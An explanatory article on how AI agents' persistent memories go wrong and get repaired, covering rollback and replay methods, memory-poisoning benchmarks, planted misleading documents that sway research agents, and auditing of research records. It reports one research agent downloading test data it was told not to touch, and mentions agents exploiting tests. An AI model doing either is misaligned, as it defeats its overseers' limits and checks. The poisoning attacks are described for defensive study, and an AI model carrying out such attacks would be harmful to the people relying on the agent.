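| Restore an earlier snapshot of the store | Every error older than the snapshot | Everything the agent has learned since |
| Reset the store | Nothing | Everything |
| Roll back the affected steps and run them again | Effects that no stored link connects to D | Little, if the links are right |

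A snapshot helps only if it predates the error. One from session 14 contains no R, H or P, but it contains D and Q, so the agent could compute R again from the same faulty data. A snapshot from session 1 doesn't contain D, but restoring it would erase 19 sessions of the agent's work on every subject.

In *selective revocation and replay post compromise recovery of explicit persisted state*, Uyar compared this kind of coarse rollback with selective replay, which withdraws only the descendants of a suspicious entry and reruns only the steps that wrote them. In a small set of scripted tests, selective replay was the only method that stopped every explicit attack and still kept some useful state. With one of the two memory designs, it kept as much as the coarse rollback with less work. Uyar's system falls back on the coarse rollback when it can't safely rerun the steps.

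Telling an agent to forget something does not reliably delete it. In most of the memory systems tested in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a forget request changed nothing in the store. The simplest system had no way to delete entries, so it saved the request as a new one.

### Rolling back and running again

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a repair that starts once an agent has given a wrong answer and someone has identified the faulty entries behind it. It has five steps:

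1. **Build a graph.** Software turns the agent's log into a graph of user inputs, steps and memory entries. The links show what each step cited and which entries it wrote.
2. **Trace the effects.** From each faulty entry, the software goes back to the step that wrote it, then follows the links forward. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.
3. **Look for other support.** An affected claim or plan survives if it also cites at least one source outside the affected part of the graph. The software applies a similar test to derived entries.
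4. **Plan the repair.** The software deletes the faulty entries. It quarantines an unsupported derived entry if that entry still contains a detail, such as a number or date, that came only from a faulty one. It also marks unsupported steps as invalid and selects those that could have influenced the answer.
5. **Replay.** The agent reruns the selected steps in their original order, including any tool calls, then writes new entries and answers again.

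In one case, the agent had to name the button that appears in the header when a user opens an article in ServiceNow, a workplace software system. The right label was "Attach to Private Task", but three memories had it as "Add to Private Task". One was a record of the page, the second a fact derived from that record, and the third a short answer ready for reuse. The repair software deleted all three, invalidated two claims and reran the lookup of the page. The agent then wrote three new memories with the right label.

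Other repairs failed on this case in different ways. After a full reset, the agent had lost useful context and answered "Edit". When a language model planned the repair, it deleted all three false memories, but the agent still produced the wrong label. A method that repairs only the log got the right answer but left the false memories in the store, where the agent could retrieve them in a later session.

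The case doesn't show that the method can find copies of an error, because the software received a list of all three faulty memories at the start.

Wang and colleagues ran the main test on GPT-4o, an old model, using 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. They inserted four kinds of fault: corrupted entries, outdated entries, entries about another user, and inaccurate summaries. A second test had 50 cases, including the one about the button, and most of these had several corrupted entries. In the table, "error came back" is the share of successful repairs after which a fresh agent, using the repaired store, got the same question wrong. All figures except the model calls are percentages, and only the last column comes from the second test.

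| Repair | Correct answer | Error came back | Faulty entries removed | Sound entries kept | Model calls per case | Correct answer, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset the store | 40.7 | 19.7 | 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Delete entries used by affected steps | 34.0 | 43.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Audit entries for their influence | 32.0 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 98.0 | 10.4 | 26 |
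| Repair the log only | 60.7 | 34.1 | 0 | 99.7 | 4.7 | 54 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 26 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 | 100 | 5.7 | 68 |
| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 100 | 100 | 24.0 | – |

Resetting and deleting did badly because the agent often could not answer without the correct entries or a corrected version of the false one. Rollback gave the most correct answers, but the error came back in about a quarter of those cases. The paper's rates for each kind of fault imply that 25 of these 34 relapses involved outdated entries. The measure also counts a case as a relapse if the right value is missing, so some of these memory stores may have lost the old value without gaining the new one.

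Rerunning nearly every step prevented most relapses but took four times as many model calls. The relapses may have been partly specific to GPT-4o. The error came back after 9.1% of successful rollbacks with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 6.1% with Qwen3.6-27B. Both rates were lower than after repairs planned by a language model. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The most elaborate part of the method was hardly used. In the main test, 141 of 143 derived entries passed the check for other support, and the software quarantined none. The check is lenient because an entry needs only one unaffected source to pass, even if that source supports only part of the claim. For example, if H cites both R and a textbook page on lithium films, H would stay active after R fails, even though the textbook page contains no evidence about the additive.

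The order of a repair matters when several agents share a store, because one agent could read H while another is still recomputing R. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) therefore withdraws all affected descendants first and publishes replacements only after validating them. It also publishes an entry only after the entries it depends on, so R would come first, then H, then P.

### Removing the false entry and keeping the rest

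An agent that repairs its own memory also has to find the faulty entries. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 310 cases of memory poisoning from office work, daily life, and code and science. In one case, a supplier's document describes a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

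The researchers ran every case on 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three language models. The table shows how far the attacks progressed, averaged over the configurations.

| Stage of the attack | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content is in the store | 84.2% |
| A later task retrieves it | 76.1% |
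| The agent adopts it | 53.7% |
| The whole attack succeeds, with an outside effect such as a leak | 50.3% |

The largest drop came between retrieving the content and adopting it, though agents still adopted about 70% of what they retrieved.

For the repair test, Chen and colleagues took a separate copy of each poisoned store and asked the agent for a general security check. They told it to compare its memory with the authoritative files and correct only what it had confirmed to be unsafe. They didn't mention the planted content.

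Agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases. In 62.5%, every sound memory on the researchers' list survived. They managed both in 56.1%, and these three figures determine the remaining combinations:

| | All sound memories kept | At least one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Malicious content still there | 6.4% | 7.3% |

If removing the malicious content and keeping every sound memory were independent, agents would have done both in 0.863 × 0.625 = 53.9% of cases, close to the actual rate. The small difference suggests that agents don't lose sound memories simply because they remove malicious content thoroughly. They kept every sound memory in 65% of the cases where they removed the malicious content, but in only 47% of the cases where they failed to. The 62.5% is a share of cases, and an agent that lost even one listed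 memory failed the test, so the share of individual memories that survived was probably higher.

Success varied widely between configurations. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of all cases in which the whole attack succeeded. The second is the percentage of poisoned cases in which the agent removed the malicious content and kept every sound memory. "Built-in" is the agent's own file-based memory, and Mem0-Graph adds links between entries that mention the same things.

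| Memory | OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | HERMES, DeepSeek V4-Pro | HERMES, MiniMax-M3 | HERMES, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 59 / 46 | 41 / 70 | 57 / 88 | 65 / 37 | 35 / 47 | 60 / 51 |
| Mem0 | 55 / 35 | 34 / 65 | 44 / 86 | 62 / 32 | 49 / 60 | 61 / 62 |
| Mem0-Graph | 53 / 39 | 34 / 56 | 41 / 87 | 60 / 32 | 46 / 55 | 59 / 35 |
| A-MEM | 56 / 88 | 39 / 89 | 54 / 93 | 56 / 21 | 41 / 49 | 47 / 24 |

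A-MEM had the best repair rates with OpenClaw and some of the worst with HERMES, so a developer can't judge a memory system apart from the agent that uses it. A system's resistance to attack also doesn't reliably predict how well it can be repaired. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM hardly changed the attack rate but nearly doubled the repair rate.

Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the three tested models, judged nearly all the results, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time.

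### A single score for recovery

A repair that removes everything false can still be useless if it also removes everything true. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, which proposes a common format for memory operations, combines three measures into one score. Let E be the share of poisoned entries removed, U the share of the store's usefulness that remains, and S its resistance to the poison re-emerging. Then

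recovery = (2EU / (E + U)) × S

The fraction is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low whenever either is low. Doing nothing gives E = 0 and wiping the store gives U = 0, so both approaches score zero.

In an invented example, a repair removes 24 of 30 poisoned entries (E = 0.8), keeps 90% of the usefulness (U = 0.9) and has resistance S = 0.75. The harmonic mean of E and U is 1.44/1.7 = 0.85, so the score is 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64. A cruder repair might remove all 30 entries permanently (E = 1, S = 1) but keep only 30% of the usefulness (U = 0.3). An ordinary average of E and U would give it 0.65, but the harmonic mean gives it 0.6/1.3 = 0.46, so the first repair scores higher.

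Munirathinam tested seven procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries of five kinds. The best one, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64 and eliminated four of the five kinds. Software that searched for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the poisoned entries looked like plausible facts.

No automatic procedure removed the fifth kind without also destroying sound material. Each of these entries came from a trusted source and contained a harmful instruction inside a legitimate fact. In the battery project, such an entry might read "D covers 240 cells over 500 cycles and needs no temperature check". Filtering by source would keep this entry, and deleting it would lose the true description of D. Munirathinam's tool quarantines such entries for a person to review, and the paper suggests cutting out only the harmful words as a future method. An agent could also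 make this problem rarer by storing one claim per entry.

Munirathinam built the memory format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and acknowledges that the results are a self-evaluation. Deleting by source, like other source filters, would harm a research agent more than these tests suggest.

### What remains after a deletion

Even when an agent deletes a false entry, the claim may survive elsewhere in its memory, such as in a summary. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, copied its records into a summary, and deleted the record that contained the code. When asked a single question, a small Qwen model still produced the code in 68% of 200 cases. Matching agents that had not seen the code never produced it.

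An error can also return when no full copy of it survives. In another test, the store held only the code's three parts, in separate entries, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. An agent that has deleted the crashed check's false verdict might rebuild it from scattered notes in its log.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Saleh et al., 2026) compared three ways of treating summaries that drew on a deleted record: rewriting them from the remaining records, deleting them, and replacing them with a redaction marker. All three reduced recovery to zero when applied to every affected summary. But the benchmark records the sources of every summary, and many real stores don't. Ding and colleagues point out that a lossy summary can destroy the links that a repair would follow.

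Repairs also need careful testing. With one answer format, two of the models Saleh and colleagues tested scored zero because the scoring program looked for the code in the wrong field. About three quarters of those models' replies contained the code.

Memory software leaves further copies that the agent never sees. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found deleted text in unused database pages, in search indexes and in a history file where Mem0 records what it has deleted. They planted 71 secrets in long conversations and deleted the original messages, but someone with access to all the files could still recover 70. When each message was encrypted separately and its key destroyed, 67 were still recoverable, because the model had copied them into the summaries and facts it wrote.

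A research agent reads only the summaries, so they matter more than the unused database pages. A hidden copy of a false claim does no harm unless someone restores a backup or rebuilds the index from old files.

Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, encrypts each derived entry with a key made partly from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying one source's key makes all its descendants unreadable, and none of the 71 secrets survived. The cost depends on how many sources each entry has. If someone deletes a random share p of the messages, an entry with f sources survives with probability

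(1 − p)^f

When 1% of messages are deleted, an entry with 4 source messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and an entry with 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% erased 3.8% of the derived entries when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

With session summaries, that loss cut the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. After the model rewrote the lost entries from the surviving material, the score rose to 27.9. An agent that keeps its raw records can therefore recover from a broad deletion, and it will have less to rewrite if it bases each derived entry on only a few sources.

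Copies also remain in the agent's current work. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a record from memory during a task had no effect, because the content was already in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. Rerunning only the affected parts removed the content and took about a ninth of the computation of a full restart. The failure of deletion fits the earlier result that correcting memory alone removed only 70.2% of an error's effect on a conversation.

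### Deleting a claim or marking it as withdrawn

Unlike an assistant asked to forget a door code, a research agent that withdraws D needs to keep some trace of it. If the agent deletes everything about D, it may download the same dataset again in session 30 with no warning that the temperatures are wrong. It would also be unable to explain why it planned the experiments in P, or to restore R if the laboratory withdraws its notice.

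In Munirathinam's format, the "forget" operation hides an entry but keeps it for later inspection. Permanent deletion is a separate option, meant for cases such as legal requests to erase personal data.

Ordinary searches should return a correction instead of the withdrawn entry, which a model might still follow. The battery agent could repair its five entries as follows:

| Entry | What ordinary searches return | What the history keeps |
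|---|---|---|
| D | "Use only the 120 cells from the sound chambers" | The full table and the laboratory's notice |
| Q | "The check did not test whether the temperatures were right" | The original verdict, with its date |
| R | A new result from the 120 sound cells | The old figure of 8% |
| H | "Unsettled until the agent has reviewed the new R" | The original reasoning |
| P | "On hold" | The plan for twelve experiments |

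The correction to D may also keep deleted rules from returning. Many of the agent's old logs treat D as sound, and the correction gives the agent a reason to exclude them when it next draws lessons from its logs.

Such a repair changes only the agent's own records. Wang and colleagues note that rollback can't undo irreversible actions outside the agent. If a technician has already run three of the twelve experiments, the agent can't recover the time or the cells. It should keep the measurements, which are still valid raw records even though the reason for making them no longer holds.

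## The risks for autonomous research agents

An agent that chose its own experiments for months could waste far more than three battery experiments. Several research agents now work with little supervision, and each keeps a memory that influences what it tries next. A false entry can put a wrong claim in a report, and it can also lead the agent to spend its budget on the wrong questions.

### What research agents store

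Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, describe a system that spends up to a month trying to improve on published machine-learning methods. Its Findings Memory holds thousands of records in three tiers:

- An Idea Finding is an untested hypothesis. A language model that has read the memory scores it from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and exploration value.
- An Implement Finding is an idea that the system has chosen to test. A coding agent runs the experiment and adds the results to the record.
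- A Progress Finding has beaten the existing method. Other agents then run further experiments on it and write a paper.

To choose the next experiment, DeepScientist picks the idea with the highest value of

w_u v_u + w_q v_q + κ v_e

The three v's are the scores for usefulness, quality and exploration value, and w_u, w_q and κ are their weights. If all three weights are 1, an idea with scores of 70, 60 and 20 totals 150 and ranks below a less promising but less explored idea with scores of 50, 50 and 90, which totals 190. The model assigns these scores after reading earlier findings, so a false Progress Finding could raise the scores of similar ideas and lead to more experiments on them.

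An idea reaches the top tier of DeepScientist's memory only if it shows a measured improvement, which stops most bad ideas. The system generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and ended with 21 innovations. But a worthless method can beat the baseline by luck. If 1% of worthless methods did so, testing 1,100 of them would produce about 11 false successes. The follow-up experiments should expose many of these. Three human experts also checked the outputs for hallucinations, so it is unclear how accurate the memory would have been without their checks.

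*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory into two parts. One lists promising and failed research directions, and the other lists data-processing and model-training methods that have worked. When the system receives a new goal, its agents retrieve the most similar entries.

Research directions stored as promising or as failed can both mislead later agents. EvoScientist ranks its ideas in a tournament and stores a summary of the top three as promising directions, so a direction can get this label before any experiment supports it. It records a proposal as failed if its engineer agent finds no code that runs within a fixed budget. A sound idea could fail this way because of a missing software package. Later agents would then tend not to try it again, as with an API recorded as having failed.

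*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset supplied by a scientist. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses and adds summaries of the results to a shared store called the world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and includes about 200 such tasks. A false summary from an early cycle can therefore influence what many later agents look for. Every statement in a final report cites a paper or the notebook containing the analysis, so a reader can trace it to its source.

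A system that withdraws a finding must also find everything that depends on it. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues considered what would happen if a Progress Finding in DeepScientist proved false after guiding dozens of experiments. The system would have to correct the later findings derived from it and the policy that chose those experiments. The survey found that neither DeepScientist nor EvoScientist measures this kind of recovery or demonstrates that a retraction reaches dependent findings. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed had any rollback mechanism, and none reported how well the system recovered after its memory was corrupted.

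### How often their findings are wrong

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. Scientists checked each one by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
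| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

A synthesis statement interprets results, much as H interprets R, and interpretations suggest the next experiment. There were only 19 of these statements, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. The scientists checked the final reports but not the world model, so it is unknown how many false statements had already influenced later cycles.

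*DISCERN*, a benchmark from September 2026 (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues), illustrates how a fault that an agent misses in its data could become a false lead. In the example, an agent looks for genes that are unusually active in one group of cells and overlooks stray RNA contaminating the sample. The contamination makes one gene appear more active than it is, so the agent calls it a marker for that group. The agent then claims that the gene drives the cells' behaviour and proposes experiments to test this.

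DISCERN tested eight models on 203 tasks that use real biological data. It tests these stages separately, with fresh inputs for each, so it can't measure how often an error persists through all of them.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Find and handle a fault, or accept sound data | 79 | 60.8% |
| Analysis | Reach a sound result despite confounding factors and misleading tool settings | 102 | 34.2% |
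| Hypothesis | Propose an explanation that fits the evidence, and revise it after criticism | 22 | 0.6% |

A perfect score is a strict standard, especially for hypotheses, where it usually also requires full marks for novelty. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, averaged 86, 77 and 73 out of 100 on the three stages.

One of the analysis tasks shows why a successful run is weak evidence that the result is correct. The default setting of a common program is wrong for the data in this task, so the program underestimates the marked region of the genome. It still finishes normally and returns a result that looks complete. An agent that stored this result could support it by citing a real log with no error message.

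Agents that noticed a problem did not always adjust their conclusions. Of the 425 analyses that got full marks for recognising the problem, 126 (30%) got only half marks for reflecting it in the conclusion. If the agent then stores only the conclusion, later sessions may have no record of the problem.

The models also raised many false alarms. They correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 tests (30%). Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight sound datasets, and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. False alarms on this scale would make real ones easy to ignore. Suppose that one dataset in twenty is faulty, and that an agent flags every faulty dataset and 70% of the sound ones. The share of its alarms that are real is then

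0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 7%

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out the computation for an entire biological study. Each of the 20 tasks supplied raw data, a research aim and detailed instructions on methods. The researchers compared the resulting files, 138 in all, with those from the published study. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, reproduced an average of 48% of the files in each task closely enough to preserve their main scientific meaning.

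Averaged over the models, the pass rate was 30% for files one step away from the raw data, 44% for files two steps away and 24% for files further away. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors may build up in long chains. This fits the low final figure, but accumulation alone should lower the pass rate at every step, and it rose at the second. The kind of analysis at each step probably matters too. The lowest-scoring runs were also more likely to contain invented or placeholder outputs, which an agent could later mistake for real results if it stored them without a label.

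### False conclusions from credible documents

Even an agent that makes no mistakes in its own analysis can adopt a false claim from something it reads. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., July 2026) tested this with a system called MisKnow-Agent, which wrote 5,933 credible-looking documents supporting false conclusions for 100 research questions. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and named source institutions of high, medium or low standing. Unlike a prompt injection, they contained no instructions for the agent.

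The researchers added these documents to the sources available to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three open-weight models. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more had little effect, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents.

Presentation made a larger difference. With three documents from high-standing institutions, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like posts. A retracted paper might also mislead agents, because it still looks like a paper and often comes from a respected institution.

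Timing had the largest effect. Agents that received the documents before starting their research adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 44.2% for those that received them during research and 85.5% for those that received them just before writing the report. Documents that arrive early leave time for later searches to contradict them. The last figure suggests a danger for persistent memory, since an agent may retrieve an old false entry just as it writes its conclusions, though the experiment used new documents rather than stored entries.

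Before the test, Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading. The five included the three models that ran the agents. Those three could therefore recognise the falsehoods when asked to check a document, but often failed to do so during a longer task. A research agent may need a separate checking step even when its model is good at checking.

Zhu and colleagues tried two such steps with DeerFlow. They instructed it to verify important claims during the research, and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. The table gives the range across the three models.

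| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both worked best for two models, but for the third it worked slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated sources as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

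Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when it found one document written to support that conclusion, and in 54% when it found three. The rate dropped to 8% when the three documents came from institutions of low standing. All these rates are for agents that had already found such documents, so they don't measure how often agents find them in ordinary research.

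### How errors could add up

The following two calculations are illustrations with assumed numbers, not estimates for any real agent. In the first, a conclusion needs 20 entries to be true, and each is 95% reliable, independently of the others. The chance that all of its support is intact is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If an agent's argument depends on several memory entries, one false entry is enough to invalidate it, though the conclusion might still be true. The less reliable the entries are, the fewer it takes to make this likely. At the 79.4% accuracy of Kosmos's statements, five independent statements would all be true only 32% of the time.

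Memory entries that share a source are not independent. Suppose 20 entries come from one dataset that has a 95% chance of being sound, and the agent makes no mistakes of its own. Then the chance that all 20 are true is also 95%. The average number of false entries is one, the same as if each entry had an independent 5% chance of being false. But independent errors usually affect only one or two entries, while a faulty dataset makes all 20 false. The agent would also see no disagreement among the entries that could alert it to the fault.

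Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the dataset has a 97% chance of being sound and the agent derives each entry correctly 98% of the time, each entry has about a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.97 × 0.98^20, or about 65%.

A shared source does more harm when memory entries are supposed to confirm one another. If three independent results are each 95% reliable, and any one of them would be enough to establish a hypothesis, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99%. If all three depend on the same source, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance is only 95%.

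The second calculation concerns time. Suppose a false finding gains three direct dependents in each round of research, and the agent has a 10% chance of catching it in each round. It lasts 1/0.1 = 10 rounds on average, so the expected number of dependents is

3 / 0.1 = 30

The agent would catch about half of such findings within seven rounds. But 12% would survive 20 rounds and gain 60 dependents each. The longest Kosmos runs tested were 20 rounds. Raising the chance of detection to 30% per round would reduce the average number of dependents from 30 to 10. The total would be higher if the dependents gained dependents of their own, which is another reason to check findings early.

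### Auditing the full record of the research

How well an auditor can detect errors depends partly on what it can see. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with a research agent that saves a checkpoint of every task, result and code version. Between rounds of research, a scientist can choose or change the next hypothesis. A separate audit agent can search the whole record, answer the scientist's questions about it and repeat analyses.

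In one experiment, the researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to identify the altered claims. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged claims that were altered and the share of altered claims that it flagged. The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very few when it had only the report.

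The auditor did less well with the records of Kosmos and a general coding agent, which were harder to search. One altered report claimed that a dataset covered 58.7% of cases in one colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Three of six audits of the Kosmos record missed this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true figure. All three audits of the coding agent's record missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. Developers therefore need to organise records so that auditors can search them.

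These tests measured whether a report matched its record. An auditor could learn from the battery agent's log that the script had stopped at file 2, but not that the temperature chamber was faulty.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people up to an hour to review a paper with planted errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
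|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference in planted errors is large, though four people per group is a small sample. The experiment can't separate the value of the record from that of an AI assistant, because the second group had both. The experiment with the auditor isolates the record better, since the same model did much worse without the record.

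A real error also occurred during the project. The research agent had to predict the effects of mutations in proteins, and the researchers had told it not to download the test data. An audit agent traced some of the research agent's stored predictions to a download of those data and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the research from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

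This is the closest any of these research agents has come to a documented repair. The researchers knew which round introduced the error, had a clean checkpoint from before it, and could accept losing all the work since. A project that discovers such an error after 50 rounds might not be able to accept that loss.

### Which links researchers have measured

A false entry causes serious harm only if an agent produces or adopts it, keeps it, builds on it and fails to correct it. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

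| Step | Evidence from research agents | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent produces a false finding | Measured in reports and benchmarks | – |
| The agent adopts a false claim from a document | Measured within single tasks, with planted documents | Tests of memory poisoning in office agents |
| The false finding stays in memory and affects later work | One documented case, the leaked test data | Many tests with conversations, office tasks and puzzles |
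| The false finding misdirects a series of experiments | An illustration, with no measured rate | Simulated research pipelines |
| An auditor finds the error | Measured with planted errors | Tests of memory checkers |
| A retraction reaches everything downstream | One restored checkpoint | Simulated pipelines with stored links |

The evidence is weakest for the middle of this chain. The simulated research pipelines of the FALLOUT benchmark come closest to measuring it, but FALLOUT sets in advance how often premises fail and when the agent has to rely on them. The likely size of the loss will remain a guess until someone tests it directly by planting a false finding in the memory of an agent such as DeepScientist, running the agent for several weeks, and counting the experiments that the finding misdirected.

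### Fields with cheap checks and fields without

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous research is harder in fields where mistakes take more time and effort to detect and where tests give less complete answers. In mathematics, a proof assistant accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials research, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and only approximates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

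The same difference affects how much harm a false memory can do. This table gives rough judgements for an agent that uses the checks available in its field.

| Work | Likelihood of a lasting false entry | Cost of building on it | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Low | Wasted attempts | High, within seconds | High |
| Software | Low to moderate, depending on the tests | Moderate, but high after release | High if the tests cover the fault | High before release |
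| Machine-learning experiments | Moderate | Computing time | Moderate | High |
| Computational biology | High | Misdirected laboratory work | Low without the raw data | Moderate |
| Laboratory research on materials | Moderate to high | Months of work | Low and slow | Low for time and materials |
| Social science based on existing records | High | Bad advice to policymakers | Low | Low once people act on it |

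Memory can be very useful when solutions can be checked exactly. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that stores lessons and strategies from its attempts at a mathematical task. On five such tasks, the system scored better in every setting than a method that retrained the model during the search. In one set-up, it also used 83% to 85% less computation. A false lesson could waste some of its attempts, but the task's scoring would still expose a bad solution.

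Code comes close to this, but tests can be wrong or incomplete, and agents sometimes exploit them. Even a formal proof establishes only the exact statement that was checked, and an agent can store a broader claim in its memory.

Agents can draw poor conclusions even when experiments are quick and need little computing power. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published machine-learning studies but withheld the methods and findings. Each experiment took less than a day on modest hardware, but the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 for recovering the known findings. Most failures came from poor plans or faulty conclusions rather than bad code. The models tested, such as GPT-5, are no longer current, but the result explains why machine learning ranks below software for detectability in the table.

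Social science findings are harder still to check, because researchers often cannot repeat the events they study. With an economist's guidance, DiscoveryAgent found that home insurance premiums in Florida rose 83% between 2013 and 2023. A second agent could repeat the calculation, but it would need other records to find a fault in the data. An explanation of the rise would be harder to test than the figure.

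### Whether experiments and reviewers will catch the errors

Ordinary research will probably expose most false findings. If H is wrong, some of the twelve experiments in P should fail. A method that doesn't work should stop beating the baseline when DeepScientist tries it on new datasets. People also check results before they rely on them. And research agents are often right. Kosmos reproduced three findings from manuscripts it had not accessed, and for one of them, its estimates for the 15 most important substances matched the original analysis almost exactly.

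This case is strongest for errors that lead to a clearly false prediction, and weaker for faults in shared data. In the example with the 15 substances, Kosmos analysed the same measurements as the original scientists, so any fault in them would have affected both analyses. If an experiment in P failed, the battery agent could also replace H with another explanation of R without doubting R or D. Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems tend to dismiss measurements that conflict with their assumptions as noise, when they should sometimes revise the assumptions instead.

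Reviewers help less if they see only the finished work, as the four reviewers who had only the paper and code found. A conference track for AI scientists accepted all six of EvoScientist's papers, but acceptance is not strong evidence that their claims were correct. Adding more language-model reviewers may help little, because their mistakes are correlated.

Experiments may also expose an error only after the agent has used much of its budget. If each of the twelve 50-hour experiments in P has a 30% chance of exposing the fault in D, the agent would run about 3.3 of them on average. That would take about 165 hours, whereas asking for the calibration records first would take one hour.
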